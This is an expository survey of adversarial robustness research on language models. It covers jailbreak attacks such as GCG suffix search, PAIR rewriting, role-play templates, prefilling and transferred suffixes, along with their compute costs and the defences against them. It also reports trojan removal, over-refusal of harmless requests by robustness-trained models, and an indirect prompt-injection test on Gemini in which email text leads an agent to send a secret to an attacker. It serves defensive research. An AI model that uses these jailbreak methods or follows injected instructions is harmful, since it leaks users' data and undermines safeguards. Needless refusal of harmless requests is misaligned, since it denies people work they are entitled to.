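An attacker who wants a chat model to answer a forbidden question has no reason to stay within a few edits. Turning "How do I pick a lock?" into "Explain how to open a lock without its key" takes seven word edits, although the original question has only six words. The request is the same, but a certificate for six edits would not cover the new wording. Adding a paragraph of invented background would take dozens of edits, even if it left the original question intact.

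Raising the radius can't solve this, because texts that need different answers may be very close together. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python breeder?" differ by one word. If a filter correctly allows the first question and blocks the second, neither decision can have a certificate that covers all single-word edits. With a radius large enough to cover paraphrases, the filter would have to treat many harmless and harmful requests alike.

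## Adversarial training of language classifiers of different sizes

Adversarial training needs only an attack and correct labels, not a certificate or a measure of distance between texts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) applied it to text classifiers whose sizes differ by a factor of up to 1,500. A few thousand training examples made classifiers of every size much harder to attack. However, attacking one text still took far less compute than the defence, and the protection largely failed when the attacker's text was moved from the end of the input to the beginning.

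### Why searching over tokens is expensive

An attack on text can't take small gradient steps as PGD does on an image, because it has to replace whole tokens. If an attacker may add ten tokens to the end of a text and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible endings. Even changing just one of the ten tokens gives 500,000 options.

The gradient estimates how much each replacement would change the loss, but replacing a token moves its vector too far for this estimate to be reliable. The attack therefore has to run the model on many promising replacements to find one that works.

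The main attack in the study, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeats this over many search steps. With Howe and colleagues' settings, each step takes one gradient and 128 test runs of the model. This is as much compute as 130 forward passes, compared with two for a step of PGD on an image. A 64-step search takes the equivalent of 8,320 forward passes, about 2,800 times as much compute as training on the resulting text once. With ten-step PGD, finding an adversarial image takes only about seven times as much compute as training on it. A program can save some of GCG's compute by reusing its calculations for the unchanged text before the added tokens.

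Howe and colleagues reuse attacked texts, because attacking every example afresh at every training step, as PGD training does, would be far too slow. In each round, they attack 200 texts, add the results to a pool, and train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They lengthen the attack search from 8 to 64 steps during training, because a search of fixed length soon stops succeeding. By the count above, the search still takes between about 70 and 550 times as much compute as the training steps.

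### The models and tasks

Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, is well suited to comparing models of different sizes because all its models were trained in the same way on the same 300 billion tokens. Howe and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, producing ten classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each classifier in the ordinary way on 20,000 examples.

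Howe and colleagues used six classification tasks. In Spam the model identifies junk email, and in IMDB it identifies favourable film reviews. In Helpful and Harmless it chooses the better of two conversations with an assistant. In PasswordMatch it checks whether two passwords are the same, and in WordLength it decides which of two words is longer. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The researchers used adversarial training only on the classifiers.

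Every attack adds a short string of tokens. This mostly avoids the problem of deciding which changes to a text preserve its label, because a few meaningless tokens at the end of an email don't turn it into spam. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack.

Besides GCG, the team used RandomToken, which tries random endings, and BEAST, which builds an ending one token at a time without using the target's gradients. The three attacks had similar budgets in the main comparison on Spam and IMDB. GCG ran for ten steps, or about 1,300 units, while RandomToken had 1,280 tries and BEAST tested about 1,225 candidates.

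### Larger models are not reliably more robust

Before adversarial training, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam.

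Larger chat models were consistently more robust on StrongREJECT, but this trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models had already had safety training, and even without an attack the smallest refused only 56% of the harmful requests, while the largest refused 98%.

Increasing attack compute had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the success rate and C is the attack compute, the results lie close to

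$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}C+b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ. With a = 1.5, which is within the range for Pythia on Spam, doubling the compute raises the success rate from 1% to 2.8%, or from 50% to 74%.

If additional attack compute were less useful against larger models, *a* would fall as models grew. Howe and colleagues fitted a line to the values of *a* for each combination of models, attack and task. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that the line accounts for.

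| Models | Attack | Task | Change in a for ten times the parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | GCG | IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Pythia | GCG | Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Pythia | GCG | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | GCG | Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pythia | GCG | PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pythia | GCG | WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pythia | BEAST | Spam | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Pythia | BEAST | Harmless | −0.09 | 0.06 |
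| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Spam | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 | GCG | Harmless | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Spam | +0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | BEAST | Harmless | −0.24 | 0.47 |

Only two of the twelve lines fit well. Both slope in the defender's favour, but one is for Helpful, a task on which no model reached 75% accuracy even on clean text. Four of the twelve slope in the attacker's favour. Each Qwen2.5 line is fitted to only four or five models.

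### What adversarial training achieved

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack from above 90% to below 20%. Those five rounds used only 1,000 attacked texts. In the first version of the study, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), adversarial training on IMDB lowered the success rate from 95% to 2% and took less than 2% of pretraining compute. Without adversarial training, going from the smallest to the largest Pythia model lowered the success rate only from 99% to 15%.

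Adversarial training usually maintained or improved the classifiers' accuracy on clean text, whereas on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on clean images by several points. One likely reason is that the attack on text could only add a few tokens in a fixed place. A classifier can learn to ignore a strange string at the end of an email and still use all the evidence in the email itself.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. Each round takes about 350 times as much compute for the 2.6-billion-parameter model as for the smallest model, which trained for 60 rounds. The larger model would have to reach the same robustness in a fraction of one round to match the smallest model's total compute. Adversarial training also didn't widen the gap between models that started out more robust and the others.

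Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST and against GCG searches twice as long as those used in training. Protection depended more on where the attack added its tokens. When it inserted them 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it put them at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once per model, because changing the beginning of a text means recalculating everything after it.

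Training on random endings, a weak attack, helped small models more than large ones. It lowered GCG's success rates against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained little robustness.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker has to spend to keep up with a defender. For each model, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time. They divided both by the model's pretraining compute and used logarithmic scales, on which a straight line means

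$$A=c\,D^{\,s}$$

A is the attack compute, D is the defence compute, s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If s = 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double the attack compute. On Spam, s was below 1 for every Pythia model, though the team doesn't give the individual values.

If s is 0.5, doubling the defence compute raises the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate by a factor of only 1.41. If the attacker also doubles their compute and a = 1.5, the success rate rises from 2% to about 3.3%. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their compute.

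However, when defenders spent the same share of pretraining compute, attackers had to spend a larger share to attack larger models. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

The first version of the study reached different conclusions. It used a 5% success rate on IMDB and found rough parity in some settings and an advantage for the attacker in others. In a talk on those results, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), co-author Adam Gleave said that doubling the defence compute doubles the attack compute needed. He also said that the balance favoured attackers and changed little with model size, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. The later experiments included Qwen2.5 and larger adversarially trained models.

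### How far the trend can be extended

The main plot is for Spam and stops at 6.7 billion parameters. The team made similar plots for IMDB, with models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and for Qwen2.5 on Spam and Harmless, with four models each. Harmless also appears in a Pythia plot, for attacks inserted near the end of the text. The other three classification tasks and the refusal of harmful requests have no such plots. The Spam result is also surprising because, in the table above, model size had almost no effect on how quickly GCG improved with compute.

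The curves for the largest models are also short. Howe and colleagues trained smaller models for more rounds so that each size used a similar amount of compute. They trained the smallest Pythia model for 60 rounds, but those with 2.6 billion or more parameters for only five. Each of these larger models' curves is therefore based on about five versions of the model, all from early in adversarial training, when robustness improves fastest.

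The defence used between about 0.01% and 1% of pretraining compute for Pythia and between 0.0001% and 0.01% for Qwen2.5. For texts of 300 tokens and an average of 36 search steps, the 200 attacks in one round take an estimated 0.03% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute, whatever its size, which is consistent with this range. The share is much smaller for Qwen2.5 because it was pretrained for longer, on an estimated 10.5 trillion tokens or more. Because the defence never used more than about 1% of pretraining compute, no one knows whether the lines stay straight when it uses 10% or 100%.

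The compute gap between defence and attack is also large. On Spam, adversarial training took between roughly 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and an attack on a single text between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶. Even for the largest models, the defence took on the order of a thousand times as much compute as one attack. But the defender trains the model only once, so attackers would have used as much compute as the defender after attacking about a thousand texts. At a 2% success rate, around 20 of those attacks would succeed.

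For any one model, using more compute for defence lowers the ratio of attack to defence compute, because the slope s is below 1. Larger models can make up for this only if c rises fast enough with model size. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. Finding adversarial examples with less compute could help the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest searching over the model's internal vectors instead of tokens.

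### Attack compute on chat models

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute used by attacks on chat models, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Besides GCG, it tested PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and JailBroken, which uses a fixed set of templates such as role-play. For the Qwen2.5 chat models, the table gives the average compute, in trillions of FLOP, at which each attack first succeeded on half the requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

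| Model size | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The absolute totals may be unreliable. They are supposed to include the compute used by the model that judges each answer, which has eight billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens. By the paper's formula, one judgement takes about 32 trillion FLOP, which is more than any total in the last column.

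GCG used 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of the increase comes from running a larger model, since the largest has about 15 times as many parameters. The number of search steps rose by only about a third. Howe and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took similar numbers of GCG steps to attack. Both studies also found that size alone is an unreliable defence.

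The template attack's compute rose only 2.8-fold, and on the largest model it was about one eighteenth of GCG's. An attacker can choose whichever working method needs the least compute, so a defence that only increases the compute needed for token searches may not raise the minimum for a successful attack. The offence–defence curves of Howe and colleagues are for GCG and BEAST, and neither study shows how adversarial training changes the compute that template attacks need.

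Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that protecting a model against one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version given further safety training on hostile prompts in ordinary language. With the extra training, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the GCG attack's rose from 36% to 67%.

An attacker may not need to search on the target model. Suffixes that GCG found on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of the requests when copied to Qwen3-8B. Searching on the small model takes the same compute however large the target is, but the success rate levelled off as the search continued.

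## Adversarial fine-tuning of chat models

A chat model has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, however the user words them. Developers teach it much of this behaviour by fine-tuning, and adversarial fine-tuning adds an attack to that stage. The token search that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 several teams replaced it with a few gradient steps on the vectors inside the model. Training then took a few hours or less on one GPU, and the models resisted many attacks made of real text. But they were also more likely to refuse harmless requests, and some kinds of attack still worked fairly often.

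### A pool of adversarial suffixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called R2D2 alongside a benchmark of 510 harmful requests. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, which took about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to attack a seven-billion-parameter model on a single request. To save time, R2D2 reuses unfinished attacks, much as free adversarial training reuses the perturbation from one batch in the next.

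The program holds a pool of 180 cases, each with a harmful request, an adversarial suffix and the harmful answer that the suffix should produce. Before every weight update, the program draws eight cases, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts a random fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The 500 training updates used 4,000 attacked prompts. At 20 minutes each, attacking them all from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

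The loss has three terms:

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here x is a harmful request with its suffix, ŷ is the harmful answer and y is a fixed refusal. The "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the "toward" term makes the refusal more likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, each with a prompt x_u and a good reply y_u. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

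Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. However, both Llama models were more robust than the R2D2 model on average across all the attacks in the benchmark. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR's rewritten requests. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of ten, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat version 6.5.

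The benchmark results are also consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone is an unreliable defence. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Gradient steps on token embeddings

In 2024 Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, stopped searching for tokens altogether. Their attack changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, in ten gradient steps of the form

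$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big)$$

where x now stands for the embeddings of the harmful request and δ for the changes to them. This is PGD, but it aims for a particular harmful answer instead of the highest loss. The projection Π limits the Euclidean length of the change to each token's embedding. For the models with seven billion parameters, the limit was between 5% and 7.5% of the average embedding length.

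Their main method, CAT, trains on the perturbed embeddings with this objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The terms have the same purposes as in R2D2, but the away term has a different formula, log p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. R2D2's away term flattens out once that answer is unlikely. Lowering p from 1% to 0.01% changes it by only 0.01, but changes log p by 4.6. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Since log p can fall without limit, they almost switch their term off once it passes a cutoff.

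A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original model, whose parameters are θ₀:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the loss is lowest when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e² (about 7.4) times as high in the attacked model as in the original model without an attack. Like SimPO, CAPO uses an output margin, but measures it under attack. The loss also rises if h overshoots the target, so training is less likely to push the model towards refusing everything.

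To keep memory use low, the team trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

### Counting the passes

Xhonneux and colleagues measured compute in forward and backward passes through the model. Five GCG steps take 2,570 passes, nearly all of them forward, while ten steps on the embeddings take 20. By their count, a complete training run takes 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT.

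The R2D2 total is probably too high for the published model. It is based on the project's public code, which uses 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts in each, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight prompts in each. With the reported settings, the same count gives a little over 10 million passes, about 45 times as many as CAT. Running times also suggest a smaller total. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on an A100, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, far more than the reported 128.

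CAT takes little compute partly because it attacks only one in eight examples. The rest are ordinary conversations, so the attack little more than doubles the passes per update, from 140 to 300. CAPO attacks every example, which multiplies its passes by six.

With a single attack step of the full length allowed, CAPO would need only 1.5 times as many passes as training without an attack. On Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, one-step training reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, but it lowered benchmark accuracy slightly more. The one-step version was tested only against GCG, and the result needs checking with other attacks because one-step training of image classifiers can collapse without warning.

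### Results by model

The table gives MT-Bench scores, the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered, and the success rates of attacks on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to search for readable prompts. The last column gives the higher of the AutoDAN and PAIR success rates.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN or PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
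| Gemma 2B | original | 5.8 | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 4.6 | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 4.6 | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | original | 8.1 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| | CAT | 7.4 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 7.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | original | 6.7 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| | CAT | 5.8 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 6.3 | 97.5% | 42.5% | 10% |
| | CAT | 6.0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
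| Zephyr 7B | original | 7.3 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5.5 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| | R2D2 | 5.7 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

The paper's results table labels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, but the text and the list of settings call it CAT. R2D2 started from the Mistral 7B base model, as Zephyr did, not from Zephyr itself.

CAT made every model much harder to attack with GCG, although training never used adversarial suffixes. Protection against rewritten requests varied much more between models. The attack success rate fell from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr but did not change on Phi-3-mini. Every model's conversation score fell, by between 0.2 points for Llama 2 and 1.8 for Zephyr.

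With only 40 requests, each success changes the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The sample was small because running GCG takes so much compute.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the embeddings to a deeper layer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to fix failures that developers cannot find by searching over inputs. One example is a trojan, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Developers who don't know the trigger can't put it in the training data, but perturbing the hidden layers might activate the same behaviour.

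Let f be the part of the network below the chosen layer and g the part above it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the min-max problem from image classification, with δ added to the hidden states instead of the input. Some perturbed hidden states cannot arise from any real input, so some training may be wasted on them. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed values to the range of the unperturbed values in the same batch.

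Casper and colleagues had mixed results for language generation. They implanted trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, then fine-tuned it on clean text, using LAT to perturb layer 4 of 32. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding attacks did with one dataset and worse with another. In some settings, both methods strengthened the trojans. The researchers also found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. They did not test whether LAT helps a model refuse harmful requests under attack.

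Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test this, with a targeted version of the attack. Instead of making the correct answer less likely, it searches for the change that makes a particular harmful answer ỹ most likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The attack perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, only at the prompt positions, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of the perturbation at each layer. The model then learns to refuse under this perturbation. Later papers describe eight or ten gradient steps as typical for such attacks.

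The full method combines refusal training, embedding attacks and latent attacks. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including its performance under a prefilling attack, which supplies the beginning of the model's reply. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column gives the number of training passes relative to refusal training alone.

| Training | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Passes |
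|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1 |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 9 |

Refusal training without any attack accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. Adding adversarial training reduces the remaining successful attacks by half or more, and only this addition helps against PAIR. It also requires nine times as many training passes and lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

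On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. One likely reason for the gap is that GCG's passes are mostly forward passes, which a GPU can process efficiently in large batches. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried untargeted LAT, which did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

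The targeted attack also worked better on trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with implanted triggers and fine-tuned them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. Ordinary preference training did not remove the harmful behaviour, but adding LAT removed most of it in all five models. For one trigger, the average safety score from a rating model rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary training and to 2.78 with LAT.

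Experiments on making models forget dangerous knowledge only partly support the hope that latent adversarial training (LAT) removes harmful abilities instead of merely suppressing them. When the models were then retrained up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forbidden material, those trained without LAT recovered 74.7% of their lost test performance and those trained with it recovered 59.9%, so much of the knowledge remained.

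### Cheaper and more varied attacks

Later work has tried to reduce the compute further or to cover more kinds of attack. MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) combines discrete and continuous attacks in training. Discrete attacks produce text that a user could type, while continuous attacks use gradient steps to find damaging changes quickly, so each can compensate for a weakness of the other.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced the compute for LAT on text classifiers. With eight gradient steps, the attack takes about two thirds of the computation in each training step. They therefore run it on a smaller copy of the model, without the 25% of MLP neurons that matter least to the loss, judged by each neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient. The full model then trains on the perturbation found with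 the copy. This saves about 20% of the FLOP per training step.

The other saving comes from training fewer parameters. He and colleagues freeze the model and learn a small correction to its hidden states h:

$$h\ \longmapsto\ h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

R defines a few directions in the hidden space, and W and b determine the new values along them. Only 0.0118% of the parameters need training. Correcting only the last token's hidden state does not work well, because attention can carry the disturbance from earlier tokens to the last one, so the correction has to cover a window of tokens at the end of the text. It works better in early or middle layers than in late ones.

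Together the two changes reduce FLOP per step by 29.6% on average, with what He and colleagues call a moderate loss of robustness. Based on their estimate of the attack's share of the compute, shortening the attack from eight steps to between four and five would save about as much. Switching from token search to gradients saves much more. The results are also for classifiers, which do not generate written answers.

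Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that targeted LAT shows the model too few kinds of failure, because each attack aims at a fixed harmful answer. Their method needs no target answer and learns 64 directions at once. It adds each direction to the hidden states at layer 10 and measures the resulting shift at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful prompts. These shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values.

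The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are large and differ in direction. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of √2 (about 1.41) if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. After ten steps of optimisation, different directions led the model to different kinds of harmful answer. The model is then trained to refuse under all of them, while a penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

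The table compares this method with targeted LAT. The attack columns give average harmfulness scores out of 100. TAP, like PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite requests. The over-refusal column gives the share of OR-Bench's harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | Code-based attack | Over-refusal | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
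| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
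| | targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Compared with four other latent training methods, the target-free method had the lowest harmfulness score in 20 of 21 combinations of model and attack. To test whether variety in the directions was the cause, Chen and colleagues trained one model with 512 directions and another with only the 64 most different ones. The two models were equally robust, and both were clearly more robust than a model trained with a single targeted direction.

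Their claim about compute is weaker. They count 0.31 passes for each adversarial direction, compared with 20 for targeted LAT, but this treats a batch of 64 directions as one pass, even though each direction requires its own arithmetic. The method still saves some computation, because the attack only has to reach layer 20 instead of the output and each set of directions is used for 20 weight updates.

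### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust by the usual measures, so attack success rates are not very informative without a test on harmless requests. Benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that identify the input as a conversation. The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly more than Zephyr, but with the template it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests in the test by Xhonneux and colleagues.

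The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", which has the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in HarmBench, but answered a more politely worded request for one. It had partly learned to refuse commands instead of harmful content. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own models, so some of the measured robustness may depend on how the test requests were worded.

CAT reduced this problem on Zephyr but did not remove it. Given 5,700 MMLU questions with the chat template, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. The CAPO version of Gemma refused none, and the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini refused two. CAPO may have led to fewer refusals because it limits how far the preference for refusal should grow, but the difference may also come from the models themselves.

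How often LAT models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on which requests are used to test them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3-8B model answered 99.8% of the harmless requests in their test. Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, whose requests are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, and found that targeted LAT raised the refusal rate of the same base model from 10% to 38%. They trained their own version of the method, so the choice of requests may not explain the whole difference. The target-free method refused 19.5% of the OR-Bench requests, but its training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so it might refuse more boundary cases from another source.

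Stronger attacks in training worsen the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the perturbation limit and β for Gemma. The resulting models ranged from highly robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original but less robust. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations beyond a certain strength increased over-refusal and even slightly reduced robustness.

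### From embeddings to real prompts

Training on perturbed embeddings does not guarantee protection against text attacks, because most real attacks lie far outside the region covered in training. Replacing a token with an unrelated one moves its embedding by about 1.4 times the average embedding length, roughly 20 to 30 times the limit that CAT used for the larger models. An adversarial suffix also adds tokens instead of moving the embeddings of existing ones.

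The protection still extended to GCG on every model tested, and the attack used in training was responsible. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without the attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. One possible explanation is that suffixes and embedding changes push the model's internal state in similar directions, since both are meant to make the model start the same harmful answer.

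Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses that the embedding attack and GCG reached on different versions of Gemma. They suggest that the embedding attack could be a low-compute test of robustness to real prompts. However, their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would give with only four models.

GCG is also the attack most like the one used in training. Rewritten requests still succeeded 77.5% of the time against Mistral 7B trained with CAT. On Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT reduced the harmfulness score by 86% for GCG but by only 15% for the code-based attack. Xhonneux and colleagues report that an attack adapted to their defence never succeeded against their models, but Sheshadri and colleagues, also using adapted attacks, still found prompts that defeated theirs.

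None of these experiments used a model with more than ten billion parameters, so they cannot show whether larger models are easier to train without over-refusal. Larger models may be, if they are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Training cost compared with pretraining

Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. This is a reasonable reference point for models of this size.

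R2D2's 128 GPU-hours come to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the A100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, or roughly 0.07% of the pretraining compute. CAT takes at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, assuming every pass processes the full 256 tokens that its settings allow. That is less than 1/60,000 of the pretraining compute. LAT is in the same range as CAT. Sheshadri and colleagues finished every run within 12 hours on eight GPUs, so R2D2 took at most 96 GPU-hours, and LAT, which uses a thirty-sixth as much compute, took under three.

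A developer could therefore attack a hundred times as many examples with CAT and still use less than 0.2% of the pretraining compute, so compute does not limit robustness at this stage of training.

Testing can take longer than training. Running GCG on 40 requests takes about 13 GPU-hours at 20 minutes per request, while the 780 updates of a CAT run take about 42 minutes at the speed Xhonneux and colleagues measured. Their experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total.

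## What developers of deployed models do

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used adversarial training on publicly deployed models. Their published accounts mostly concern agents, which are models that read emails, browse websites and take actions for a user. An agent can be targeted by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

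Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem, because an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. For example, a stranger can steal data by getting the model to forward an email, which is a normal task when the user asks for it. The model therefore has to learn whose instructions to follow. All three developers report progress, but attackers who adapt or try repeatedly still sometimes succeed.

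### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. In the tests, each conversation contained an invented secret, such as a passport number. The user asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event, and the retrieved text contained the attacker's instruction. An attack succeeded only if the model made a valid function call that sent the correct secret to the attacker. The attacker knew neither the secret nor the conversation, so the same text had to work in many conversations.

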